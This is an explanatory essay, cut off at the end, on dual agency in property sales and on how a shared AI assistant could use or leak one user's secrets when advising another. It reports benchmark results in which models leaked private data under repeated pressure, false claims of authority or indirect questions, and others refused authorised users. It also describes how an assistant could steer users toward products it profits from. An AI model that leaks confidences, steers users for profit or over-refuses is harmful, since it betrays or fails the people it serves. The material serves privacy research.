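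These rules protect both clients' secrets by barring agents from giving advice that would draw on them. FTC staff had already concluded that it might be "virtually impossible" for a dual agent to advise both sides on price. An AI assistant that knew both sides' limits in the flat sale could follow the Illinois rules by giving the buyer a list of recent sales and refusing to suggest an offer. This would keep the seller's limit secret, but the buyer would not get the help he most wanted, which was advice on how much to offer.

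In designated agency, a firm with clients on both sides tries to restore the advice by assigning one agent to the buyer and another to the seller. Each can advise her own client fully on price but must not tell her colleague that client's limit. In some states, including Massachusetts, the broker who appoints them becomes a dual agent and must stay neutral.

California treats two agents in one firm differently, as *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Co* (2016, summarised by Justia) made clear. Coldwell Banker represented both the buyer and the seller of a luxury house, and both agreed to this dual agency. Each had their own salesperson, from different offices of the firm. The marketing material listed the house at about 15,000 square feet, much larger than its building permit indicated, and after the sale the buyer sued both the firm and the seller's salesperson.

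The seller's salesperson argued that he owed the buyer no fiduciary duty because he had worked only for the seller. The trial judge agreed, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. Under a state statute, a salesperson acting for a firm owes each party the same duty as the firm does. Because the firm was the buyer's agent, the seller's salesperson also had a duty to find out and disclose facts that materially affected the value or desirability of the house. By the same reasoning, the buyer's salesperson owed duties to the seller.

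The ruling concerned facts about the property, and California separately barred dual agents from revealing either side's price limit without consent. But a buyer in California cannot assume that his agent is free to favour him just because the seller is working with a different agent at the same firm.

A transaction broker owes loyalty to neither the buyer nor the seller. She helps the parties complete the sale, and in some states she may work with both. Brobeck counted 25 states that allowed transaction brokerage. In Florida, where it is the default, the broker must deal honestly, use skill and care, and disclose known facts that materially affect a home's value. Unless the client agrees otherwise in writing, the broker may not reveal that the seller would accept less than the asking price or that the buyer would pay more than his written offer. The buyer's limit is therefore safer with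 her than it was with a sub-agent, but she has no duty to help him get the lowest price.

Brobeck, drawing on a 2018 article, lists eight states that ban dual agency: Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Kansas, Maryland, Oklahoma, Texas and Vermont. All eight still let one agent work with both a buyer and a seller, but most forbid the agent to promise full loyalty to both. Texas, for example, lets a broker act as an "intermediary" with both sides' written consent. The broker must be impartial but may appoint a separate agent to advise each client, which looks much like designated agency.

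British Columbia went further and, since June 2018, has barred an individual agent from representing both sides of a sale, except in remote places with too few agents for each side to have its own. If a conflict arises between two existing clients, the agent must stop representing at least one of them, much as *Mothew* would require in England. The seller's agent may still deal with a buyer who has no agent, but must first warn the buyer of the risks. Two designated agents from the same firm can act on opposite sides.

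### Did sellers get a lower price?

A listing agent has a reason to prefer a buyer with no agent, because she can then keep the whole commission. Brobeck imagines one choosing between an offer of $290,000 from a buyer she could deal with directly and $300,000 from a buyer with another agent. If the commission is 6%, she would earn $17,400 from the lower offer and $9,000, half the commission, from the higher one. The seller would receive $9,400 less from the lower offer after commission.

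Deng, Seiler and Sun (2019), in *Brokerage Choice, Dual Agency and Housing Market Strength*, build a model around this choice. Let $P_{in}$ be the best bid from a client of the agent's own firm and $P_{ex}$ the best bid from outside, and let $b_{in}$ and $b_{ex}$ be the shares of the price that the agent earns in each case. An agent who cares only about her own pay takes the in-house bid whenever

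$$b_{in}P_{in} > b_{ex}P_{ex}.$$

In the model, the seller leaves the decision entirely to the agent. Real sellers can refuse a low offer, although many would not know that a better one was likely.

The largest estimated price loss comes from Hawaii. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) covers about 2,000 home sales from before the 1984 disclosure law and about 2,000 from after it. It counts a sale as dual agency if both agents worked for the same firm, and adjusts statistically for differences between the properties. Dual agency lowered the price by 8.0% before the law and by 1.4% after it. On a £415,000 flat, 8.0% would be about £33,000, which is more than the whole range over which the buyer and seller are bargaining, and 1.4% would be about £5,800.

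The fall is consistent with disclosure making sellers more careful. The law may also have changed which sales involved dual agency, since wary sellers could now refuse it, leaving only those with less to lose. A comparison of two periods in one state cannot easily separate these explanations from other changes in the market.

Kadiyali and colleagues found no overall effect on price in 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007. They controlled for the house's features and list price, the agents and firms involved, and the area and year. Two opposite effects roughly cancelled out, so some clients lost out even though the average effect was zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, suggests how these effects arose. In some very fast sales, list and sale prices were higher, as if agents who already had an in-house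 client willing to pay more had persuaded sellers to raise the asking price. In other sales, agents seemed to be pressing sellers to accept less.

The Long Island listing records do not show whether the agent working with the buyer was really the seller's sub-agent, who would tend to push the price up. This gap could hide losses to sellers, but Kadiyali and colleagues argue that such misclassification cannot explain their findings.

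Deng and colleagues studied sales of single-family homes in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia between 1993 and 2013. In-house sales fetched lower prices on average and were more common when the market was weak. Firms that were good at matching their own clients also made more in-house sales, which offset part of the price loss.

The newest figures come from the property website Zillow (2026), which analysed about 6.8 million American sales from 2023 to 2025. In 4.7% of them, one agent represented both buyer and seller, an arrangement called dual agency. *Sellers lose over $2K on typical dual agency transaction* (Real Estate News, 2026) puts the loss at about $2,165 per seller. Zillow also estimated that people who sold outside the listing services lost 1.3%, or about $4,230, which implies a typical price of roughly $325,000. If dual agency homes cost about the same, their sellers lost around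 0.7%. Zillow has an interest in the subject because it earns money from agents who want to find buyers and benefits when sellers list their homes openly.

Selection could account for part of these losses. A seller who needs to move next month may accept both a dual agent and a low offer, and a database that records bedrooms and floor area will not show that she was in a hurry. The Virginia results suggest that market conditions could also distort the estimates. If in-house sales are more common when the market is weak, a study that does not adjust fully for the market will overstate how much the agents lowered prices.

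Brastow and Waller (2013), in *Dual Agency Representation*, found that dual agency sales were more likely near the beginning or end of the seller's contract with the listing agent. An agent may sell early because she already has a buyer waiting. Near the end, she may be about to lose the listing on a house that nobody else wants. Dual agency sales at either time are therefore not a representative sample of all homes for sale.

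The Long Island and Zillow results suggest that sellers now lose little on average, perhaps less than 1% of the price. The 8.0% figure from Hawaii comes from sales made before firms had to tell clients that they represented both sides.

### Were sales faster, and did buyers get the right house?

In Hawaii, dual agency sales took about 8.5% less time than other sales before the disclosure law and 8.1% less after it, even though the price loss shrank by more than four-fifths. If agents had been selling quickly only by accepting low offers, much of the time saving should have disappeared too. A firm that already knows a suitable buyer can save time without cutting the price, but this is also a form of selection, because a house with a buyer waiting would probably have sold quickly anyway.

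Other evidence on speed is mixed. Kadiyali and colleagues mention a study of Indiana sales in which dual agency had no effect on price but made sales faster. In the early version of their own study, they also linked dual agency with faster sales, but in the published article they described the link as less clear.

A buyer may pay a fair price and still end up with a house that doesn't suit him. Han and Hong (2015) investigated this in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, using sales from 2001 to 2009 in a large North American metropolitan area. A buyer might choose a house listed by his agent's own firm because it suited him best, or because the agent had steered him towards it. The agent could, for example, show him the firm's listings first, or show him unattractive houses from other firms before the one she wanted to sell.

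To distinguish these explanations, Han and Hong compared agents whose firms took a share of every commission with agents who paid their firm a fixed fee and kept the whole commission. Firms that took a share had a reason to reward in-house sales. Their agents were more likely to sell in-house, especially when the listing agent was offering buyers' agents a low rate. This difference narrowed considerably after an Ontario law required agents to tell clients in writing about in-house sales. If agents had sold in-house only because the firm's houses suited its buyers better, the law should not have affected the two groups so differently.

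Han and Hong then estimated how many in-house sales involved steering. They inferred each buyer's tastes from the features of the house he bought, and used those tastes to estimate how well houses listed by his agent's firm and by other firms would have suited him. If he bought in-house when another firm's house would have suited him better, something must have made that house harder to choose. They used the differences in agents' pay and the change in the law to work out how much of that difficulty came from the agent.

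On this estimate, buyers' own preferences explained 64.3% of in-house sales, and agents' promotion probably explained the rest. Han and Hong also estimated that the disclosure law made buyers in the area better off by $690 million in total. These figures depend on how well recorded features capture what a buyer wants. A buyer who chose a house because his sister lived on the same street could look like someone whose agent had steered him.

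Listing agents can make a dual agency sale more likely before any buyer appears. Inman (2019) describes a study by Li and Waller of 313,192 listings in central Virginia from 1999 to 2015. They found evidence that some listing agents encouraged such sales by offering other agents a smaller share of the commission, negotiating longer contracts with sellers and putting less information in the shared database. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) adds that some agents delay showing a house to other agents' clients while they look for their own buyer. The seller may never learn that she lost buyers this way.

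A company that takes a cut of its AI assistant's sales, as Meta plans to do with Muse, would have a similar reason to steer users. Han and Hong's results suggest that the assistant would often recommend what the user wanted anyway, which would make steering harder to notice when it recommended something else.

### Is there a case for using one agent?

Commission should be lower when a sale involves one agent instead of two. Brobeck points to Britain, where the seller usually hires an estate agent who also deals with buyers. The average commission there was 1.4%, according to a consumer group's survey. American sellers have usually paid 5 or 6%, on the assumption that two agents will share it.

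The saving helps clients only if the agent passes it on. Brobeck found no evidence that American transaction brokers ever charged less than agents who owed full loyalty, and he advises sellers to ask for two percentage points off the commission when one agent handles both sides. At the $325,000 price implied by Zillow's figures, even one point would save the seller $3,250, more than the estimated loss of $2,165, so she may be better off overall. A seller who gets no discount pays for two agents' work and may also get a lower price.

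Knowledge of both sides can be useful too. Han and Hong found that larger firms tended to make better in-house matches because they had more houses to choose from. An agent who knows the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest can also tell at once whether a deal is possible. But the Illinois rules make this knowledge harder to use, because the agent may not reveal either limit without permission or suggest a price that would bring the two sides together.

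Designated agency should give each client an adviser while keeping the firm's knowledge. The early version of the Long Island study found little difference between sales with one agent and sales with two agents from the same firm, so the second agent may not have changed much. Agents told Kadiyali and colleagues that firms often held meetings where agents described their listings and what their buyers wanted. The second agent is still worth having, because her client can at least ask what to offer and get an answer. Whether separate AI agents from one company would do better depends partly on what they share.

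Transaction brokerage gives clients a more accurate idea of what they will get than dual agency does, if they know which kind of agent they have. Brobeck notes that Florida does not require brokers to disclose the relationship, even though most Americans expect loyalty from any agent who works with them. The price studies mostly compare in-house sales with sales between firms, so they do not show whether buyers and sellers do better with a transaction broker than with a dual agent.

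A complete ban is hard to justify by the effect on prices alone. Kadiyali and colleagues found little evidence that a ban would make people better off. Brobeck still favours one, but in the Consumer Federation of America's announcement of its 2021 report, he accepted a single agent for both sides if the agent greatly reduced her commission, acted only as a facilitator, and had both clients' full knowledge and approval.

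The better argument for a ban is that dual agents offer representation they can't fully provide. Under rules like those in Illinois, a client's own agent is not allowed to advise him on price, the most important term of the sale. British Columbia avoids this problem by banning dual agency, with an exception for remote areas, where a restricted agent may still be better than none. That exception would make less sense for an AI assistant, since a company can start a second session for the other user wherever the users live.

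## May the assistant use one user's secrets when it advises the other?

The Illinois ban on suggesting an offer stops a dual agent from using the seller's secret to advise the buyer, even if the agent never reveals it. Without the ban, an agent who knew that the seller would accept £400,000 could recommend offering £401,000 and give no reason.

An AI assistant with access to both users' conversations could do the same. It could also tell the buyer the seller's minimum, or let him infer it from a hint, a refusal to answer a question it would normally answer, or a more confident tone when his planned offer is high enough.

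Researchers have mostly studied disclosure. In the salary database test by Yang and colleagues, the privacy score measures whether the assistant avoids revealing information to people who aren't permitted to see it. An assistant that used the seller's minimum without mentioning it could get full marks on such a test. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and machine learning from the previous decade. Of these, 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% dealt with the other risks the review identified, including what a model can infer about people and what an agent leaks while carrying out a task.

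### What the law says about silent use

American law treats using a secret as a wrong even when the secret is not disclosed. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must not "use or communicate" a principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's. The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* gives the example of a lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy and develop several pieces of land. Without the first client's informed consent, the lawyer may not recommend that another client buy one of them, even if the lawyer doesn't reveal the plan.

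The lawyers' rule bars only uses of a client's information that disadvantage that client. A lawyer who learns during one client's case how a government agency interprets trade law may use that knowledge for other clients. By the same reasoning, if an assistant learned from the seller's chat that the local council is slow with property searches, it could warn the buyer to start early.

In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords stopped an accounting firm from helping Brunei's state investment agency trace money in an investigation that was partly against the interests of the prince, a former client. The firm had learned a great deal about his finances while helping him with a lawsuit. Lord Hope wrote that the duty to a former client goes well beyond not deliberately disclosing his secrets, and that the adviser must also make sure nobody can use them against him.

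Another English judge, however, required a firm to act on a secret that it was not allowed to reveal. Mondaq's article *Chinese Walls of the Mind* describes *Omega Trust v Wright Son & Pepper*, in which solicitors advised a lender on a loan guaranteed by a Mr Sharif. They had acted for Sharif before and knew that he had not paid their fees. They did not run a bankruptcy search on him, although someone had presented a bankruptcy petition against him 12 days before the loan went through. The borrower never repaid the loan. The judge held that the solicitors did not have to tell the lender about the unpaid fees, and that solicitors have no general duty to run a bankruptcy search on a guarantor. He still found these solicitors negligent for not running one, because they knew Sharif had not paid them.

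The Mondaq article argues that this part of the decision is wrong, because information that is confidential to one client should not be used for another, least of all against the client who gave it. The article also raises the question of what a solicitor should say if the lender wants to know why he ordered the search. A firm could easily have avoided these problems by searching every guarantor, since a search cost only £1. This would have protected the lender without using Sharif's secret, and ordering the search would have revealed nothing about him.

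### One offer for the flat

Changing the figures in the flat sale shows how much silent use is worth. The buyer would now pay up to £350,000. He thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between £280,000 and £360,000, and he can make one final offer, which she accepts if it meets her minimum.

If he offers $p$ thousand pounds, she accepts with probability $(p-280)/80$, and he then gains $350-p$. On average he gains

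$$\frac{(350-p)(p-280)}{80}.$$

A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves him with less. The best compromise is £315,000, halfway between her lowest possible minimum and his own limit. He then has a 44% chance of gaining £35,000, which is worth £15,300 on average. The seller gains the difference between the price and her minimum, which averages £7,700, including failed offers.

An assistant that knows the seller's minimum can recommend that the buyer offer exactly that amount, if it is no more than £350,000, without telling the buyer anything about her. The buyer's average gain then doubles to £30,600. The seller's falls to zero, because she always sells at the lowest price she would accept.

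But keeping the secret also prevents some sales that would benefit both sides. At £315,000 the sale fails whenever the seller's minimum is between £315,000 and the buyer's limit of £350,000. This happens about 44% of the time and, averaged over all cases, loses £7,700 in possible gains. So when the assistant uses the secret, half of the buyer's extra £15,300 comes from the seller and half from sales that would otherwise have failed.

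Those rescued sales are the best argument for letting the assistant use what it knows. But the argument holds only if the seller has told the assistant the truth. A seller who would accept £300,000 and knows that the assistant will recommend whatever figure she gives has good reason to say £330,000. If she guesses too high and says £355,000, she loses a sale that she and the buyer both wanted. The full £30,600 is therefore available only while sellers don't know how the assistant works.

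### How a refusal can reveal the answer

An assistant that tries to be discreet by answering only when it has good news still reveals information about the seller's minimum. The buyer asks whether £300,000 would be enough. The assistant says yes if the seller would accept it, and otherwise says that it can't comment. If it says yes, he offers £300,000. If it won't comment, he learns from the refusal that her minimum is higher, and his best offer becomes £325,000.

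| What the buyer's offer is based on | His offer | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from the seller | £315,000 | £15,300 | £7,700 |
| Whether £300,000 is enough | £300,000 or £325,000 | £20,300 | £6,400 |
| Her exact minimum | Her minimum, up to £350,000 | £30,600 | £0 |

Some hints would help both the buyer and the seller. If the buyer had asked about £315,000, a refusal would have led him to raise his offer to £332,500, and both would have gained on average. But the buyer chooses the question, and the most profitable one for him, about £303,000, leaves the seller worse off than if the assistant had revealed nothing.

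He can also keep asking. Each answer or refusal can halve the range in which her minimum might lie, so seven questions could narrow a range of £80,000 to £625. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar attack on credit card numbers in *Declassification*, a survey of how computer systems release secrets. If a system reveals up to four digits of a card number at each purchase, and an attacker can choose which four, he can collect the whole number over several purchases. Even a failed login reveals that the guess was not the password.

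### The strictest test

Requiring the assistant to give one user the same advice whatever the other user has told it would prevent silent use as well as disclosure. The buyer should get the same recommendation of £315,000 whether the seller has told the assistant £290,000, has told it £340,000, or has never used it.

Computer scientists call this property non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed it as a precise way to say what one user of a shared computer may learn about another. Let $w$ be the full sequence of commands that all the users have given, and let $\text{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees afterwards. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from a group $G$ deleted. The group does not interfere with $u$ if

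$$\text{out}_u(w)=\text{out}_u(p_G(w))$$

for every possible sequence $w$. In the flat sale, $G$ is the seller and $u$ is the buyer. A tester could take the record of both conversations, delete everything the seller wrote and run the assistant again. The buyer should see the same advice.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the tester would have to run each version many times and compare the results. If the assistant recommended £300,000 on average when the seller had said £290,000, and £325,000 when she had said £320,000, it would be using her secret even if no reply mentioned her. The tester would not need to know how the assistant reached its advice. This is useful because an agent's plan can include intermediate steps that the user never sees, as *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out in its survey of privacy in AI agents.

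In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a computer file does not exist at the start. If other people's actions on the file must not affect what a certain user sees, the computer must always report to him that the file does not exist, even after someone has created it. This keeps the secret, but the report is false once the file exists. An assistant can avoid lying by telling every buyer that it does not discuss other people's conversations, which is true whether or not the seller has had one.

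Goguen and Meseguer did not try to cover secrets that someone works out from information he is allowed to have. If the buyer sees online that the seller has already bought another house, he may guess that she is in a hurry. Even an assistant that passed the test could not prevent this.

### When both users want the information to pass

The strict test also forbids things that both users want. Suppose the buyer's surveyor has to visit when the seller is at home. If the assistant proposes Thursday because the seller is away on Wednesday, her diary has affected what the buyer sees, so the assistant fails the test. In Yang and colleagues' meeting task, the assistant succeeds only if the chosen time suits everyone who has to attend, which it could not ensure without using one person's diary in its replies to another.

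Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions. A policy can let two groups of users affect each other only through a named channel. In the flat sale, the channel could carry formal offers and replies. The assistant's advice to the seller could then change when the buyer raised his offer, but not when he privately admitted he could pay more. A policy can also let one user grant another a permission and later withdraw it.

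Sabelfeld and Sands describe delimited release, a more exact way to limit what information passes. The designers list which facts about a secret the system may release. If two versions of the secret give the same permitted facts, an outsider must see the same result in both. For example, the seller might let the assistant release only the hours when a surveyor can visit. The buyer must then get the same reply whether the seller is out on Wednesday for work or for a hospital appointment.

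Delimited release can also describe a bad agreement. If the seller permits the assistant to reveal whether she would accept £300,000, the assistant is then allowed to do what cost her money in the example above. The technique can be used to check that the assistant has kept to an agreement, but someone still has to decide what it should allow.

### What was the secret told for?

Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people should gather and pass on information in line with the norms of the setting it belongs to. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* illustrates this with a patient who would not mind her doctor sharing her records with another doctor but would object if he sold them to a marketing company.

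On this theory, information can be shared without violating privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as confidentiality or the consent of the person it concerns. Changing any of the five may turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

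A job candidate might tell the assistant that she plans to ask for £52,000 but would accept £45,000. If the employer then asks the same assistant what to offer, the assistant may take the £52,000 into account once she has asked for it, because she intends the employer to hear that figure. She disclosed the £45,000 only to get advice, so using it against her would break the terms on which she shared it. She might willingly show her income to a landlord, since, as Nissenbaum notes, building owners expect tenants to provide details of their finances.

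Dating history is a harder case. A woman tells the assistant that her last relationship ended because her partner drank too much, and the man she is about to meet asks it where to take her. The assistant should not tell him about her former partner, because people usually decide for themselves when to discuss an old relationship with a new partner. But it could suggest a café instead of a bar without saying why. She would probably approve, and the lawyers' rule would allow it because it does not disadvantage her. If he asks why it ruled out bars, though, the assistant must either reveal what she said or hide its real reason. It could avoid this choice by suggesting cafés to everyone who asks about a first date, much as the solicitors could have searched every guarantor.

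The woman may also have asked the assistant about a chronic illness. Nissenbaum says that prospective employers and users of dating sites, among others, might want to know about someone's health. She argues that weighing their interests against the patient's is not enough, because the purpose of health care matters too. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stop seeing them, which can also endanger others. People who expected an assistant to use their health questions when advising an employer would also stop asking, or ask under a false name. Nissenbaum accepts some exceptions to confidentiality, such as reporting communicable diseases to public health officials.

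Contextual integrity has two weaknesses as a guide for a shared assistant. The first is that it describes information passing from a sender to a recipient, but when the assistant silently uses the seller's figure, the figure never reaches the buyer. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add the use of information as another feature, and that she is increasingly persuaded. The flat example supports him, because the assistant cost the seller her whole gain without telling the buyer anything.

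The theory also includes a presumption in favour of established norms, but people have had little time to develop any for confiding in an assistant that also advises their counterparty. Nissenbaum thinks we can still judge a new practice by who gains and loses, which ethical values are at stake, and what the setting is for. In the flat sale, people consult an adviser about price to get help in bargaining, so an adviser that uses what they tell it to help the other side defeats that purpose.

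### Full separation, approved purposes or a shared pool?

One policy a company could base on these ideas is full separation, under which the assistant advises each user as if the other had never used it. It keeps a separate memory for each person and cannot open the seller's while it is helping the buyer. This is the simplest way to pass the strict test, because the assistant has no access to the other user's secrets when it gives advice.

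English courts have asked some human advisers to keep a similar separation. An article on Mondaq describes a line of cases about solicitors who act for both a borrower and a lender. A solicitor need not tell the lender what he learned in earlier work for the borrower, unless it reveals that the borrower is defrauding the lender or has committed a serious crime. He still knows it, though, and the article raises the question of how a lawyer who knows the extent of one client's insurance cover could put it out of his mind while advising someone who is suing that client.

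In a group chat, full separation means that the assistant may use only what people have written in that chat. If it used the seller's private memory to answer her there, the buyer would read the answer too. The assistant can easily refuse questions about the other person's secrets, because it can truthfully say that it has no access to other people's conversations. However, it cannot use the two users' private diaries to arrange the surveyor's visit, and it cannot save any of the 44% of sales that fail at £315,000.

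A less strict policy lets the assistant use private information only for purposes that both users have approved. The seller and buyer might let it compare their diaries to arrange visits, but use no other private information. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for assistants with several users, keeps each user's private information apart from a shared space that all authorised users can see. A policy based on approved purposes needs a more detailed memory than this, because the assistant must record who gave it each fact, who may learn it and what it may be used for. In a group chat that includes the buyer's brother, the seller's agreement that the buyer may know when she is away does not extend to the brother.

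A user's approval for the assistant to use her secrets has to be specific. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticised the assumption that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree to a website's terms. A seller who lets the assistant use her information "to help the sale go through" may not realise that this could include the lowest price she would accept. If she later withdraws her approval, the assistant can stop using the information, but the buyer will still know what he has already learned.

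Two facts approved for sharing can also combine to reveal something nobody approved. Nissenbaum retells a story about a priest at a party who mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the priest's first penitent. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer.

With an openly shared pool, both users can read everything that either of them tells the assistant. Group chats already work in much this way. The assistant needs only one memory and has no secrets to protect by refusing questions. If the buyer and seller both entered their true limits and settled halfway between them, each would gain £15,300 on average. When the buyer instead makes his best offer without knowing the seller's secret, he gains the same amount and she gains half as much. But both have a reason to misstate their limits, and the seller will probably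 write only what she would say to the buyer directly. The pool also has to start empty, because adding the seller's earlier private chats would break the terms on which she wrote them.

A company can use different policies for different kinds of information. Pooling users' information suits a survey report, and using it only for approved purposes suits the two diaries. Full separation is the safest of the three for price limits, because a mistake in applying an approval could cost the seller her entire gain.

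### Why refusals must be uniform

An assistant with access to users' secrets must refuse certain questions in the same way whether or not it has anything to hide. If a buyer asks whether the seller is in a hurry, the assistant might say "no" when she isn't and "I can't discuss that" when she is. Anyone who knew this habit would take the refusal to mean yes. To reveal nothing, the assistant has to give the same refusal for hurried sellers, patient ones and those who have never used it. If it refused only when the seller was a user, the refusal would reveal that she was one.

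The rest of the reply must not depend on the seller's secrets either. If an assistant refuses to say whether £300,000 is enough, but then suggests £325,000 only to buyers who need to offer more, it has told them that £300,000 is too low. It could instead base its suggestion on recent sales and what the buyer has said. A delay can also be revealing if the assistant takes longer to refuse because it searched the seller's records first.

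Human advisers face the same difficulty. In *Kelly v Cooper*, Kelly asked his estate agent whether Ross Perot might raise his offer, and a Mondaq article raises the question of how she could have answered fully without disclosing what she knew about the house next door. She could have declined to answer without arousing suspicion if she had told all her clients from the start that she never predicted what a buyer would pay. If she usually made such predictions, refusing to make one for Kelly would have suggested that she knew something.

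Uniform refusals can easily lead to over-refusal, which means declining requests that a user was entitled to have met. An assistant that refused every question about the seller would not ask her whether she was leaving the curtains, though she would be happy to say. It is better to refuse by subject, so the assistant could always refuse questions about price limits, health and reasons for moving, but pass questions about curtains to the seller.

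The company has to settle this list before the seller confides anything. If the assistant started refusing questions about divorce only after she had mentioned hers, a buyer could learn of it from the refusal.

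## Do current AI models keep two users' information apart?

Current models do not keep users' information apart reliably enough to be trusted with both price limits in the flat sale. In tests published in 2026, some models gave secrets to people who had no right to them. Others kept the secrets but also turned away people who were entitled to an answer.

Tests of this kind go back to ConfAIde, a 2023 set of short scenarios in which models revealed information that people would have withheld. MAGPIE (2025) tested several agents working on a shared task. Li and Shi (2026) note in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that MAGPIE's agents leaked a great deal even with explicit privacy instructions, although none was trying to extract information. The newest tests add several users, or a counterparty who presses for information.

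### One assistant, several users

Yang and colleagues used their protocol for shared assistants to build a standard set of test tasks, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on it. In their formula for weighing users' interests, the rules on authority and access are hard limits. The assistant may not grant a junior person's request when it conflicts with a senior person's, and it may reveal private information only to people with permission to see it. Because the researchers set the weights and rules themselves, Muses-Bench measures whether a model follows rules for several users, but not whether it can work out fair ones.

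In the first task, two to ten users give the model instructions, and if two conflict, it should follow the more senior user's. One score measures whether the model accepts the right instructions, and another whether its response meets the checkable requirements in those instructions, such as a word limit.

In the access task, the model guards a restricted resource and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to get it over ten rounds, sometimes by claiming false authority, pressing for a quick answer or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing, and the usefulness score is the share of authorised users who receive the full content. In the last task, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of these cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

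| Model | Right instructions accepted | Requirements met | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked information, but it failed to serve about two in five of the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 served more of them but leaked more often. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, served more of them than Claude Sonnet 5 and leaked less often, so a model can be more useful without leaking more.

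Persistence helped people get access they weren't authorised to have. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 after one round to 91.1 after ten. In one conversation, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request for vault access. After more pressure, it gave away a secret session ID while still saying that direct access was prohibited.

Yang and colleagues also reran the access task with only one person talking to the model. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users in this setting, compared with 60.3% when others were present. But it leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, and never when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell 6.6 points over the conversation with one person and 20.2 points with several. The presence of other people therefore affects how well a model keeps secrets, but whether it helps or hurts depends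 on the model.

Disagreement between users also caused mistakes. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of requirements when users' instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. In the meeting task, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for the four models tested when a single organiser answered from everyone's calendar and the constraints stayed the same, so keeping track of several people was harder for the models than finding a free hour.

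None of the three tasks closely resembles the flat sale. In the first, an organisation ranks the users. In the second, a list sets out who may see what, and in the third, everyone wants the meeting to happen. In the flat sale, the buyer and seller have equal standing and want different prices, and nobody has given the assistant a list.

### When a whole group reads the reply

In a group chat, everyone sees a careless reply. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) simulated 562 workplace chats in which an assistant spoke for one employee in a team of 20. The assistant's notes mixed private facts, such as a chronic illness, with practical ones, such as the employee's wish to avoid extra shifts. Each chat ended with a question. In this example, a good answer would mention the shifts but not the illness.

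The researchers first told the models which people should not learn the private facts. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of replies meant for one such person and in 26.7% of replies to a group. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups than to one person. Without that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of group replies. A strict privacy instruction cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. An instruction to check each piece of information in steps kept more answers useful (71.9%) but allowed more leaks (12.9%).

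To find out why models leaked information, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present, who already had the information, and whether the whole group should have it. Small models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest models mostly got that right, but many of their leaks came from misjudging what was appropriate to share with the whole group. Many others occurred even though the model had answered all the simpler questions correctly, so teaching such a model the rule again may do little good.

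A reply can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) measures how often a reader could infer a sensitive fact from an assistant's message, and subtracts the rate for an assistant that never had the fact. This is similar to deleting everything the seller wrote and checking whether the advice to the buyer changes. GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 tended to leak in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.71 across 98 cases. The buyer's and seller's assistants might therefore share weaknesses even if they came from different companies.

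Long-term memory can also leak one user's information to another. *GateMem* (2026) simulates hospitals, offices, schools and households where many people add to one memory and later ask questions of it. When given the full history, GPT-5.4 answered 89.6% of legitimate questions in the office but broke the access rules in 33.9% of the cases that tested them. Another version, which searched the memory and used the access rules to choose what to retrieve, broke them in 19.9% of cases and answered 76.0% of legitimate questions. In the hospital, this filtering reduced useful answers from 91.4% to 37.1%, while violations stayed at about 10%.

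Indirect questions caused many of the failures. In one example, a patient's relative asked whether a record was "the Ortega patient with dermatology" or a chart about a sexually transmitted infection. One system confirmed dermatology in an answer it had labelled as redacted. Deleted information could also leak when someone guessed it and asked for a yes or no. If the seller asked the assistant to forget her £400,000 limit, the buyer might still learn it by asking whether her limit had been £400,000.

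### An agent with one user can leak too

Giving each side its own agent avoids some of these problems, since the buyer's agent never receives the seller's limit. But the seller's agent has it and may reveal it to the buyer. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench to test this. In each of its 75 situations, a model acts for one principal while another model plays the counterparty, probing and pressuring it. Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.

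The benchmark covers six kinds of failure. Most of the examples below come from a used-car sale in which the seller asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000.

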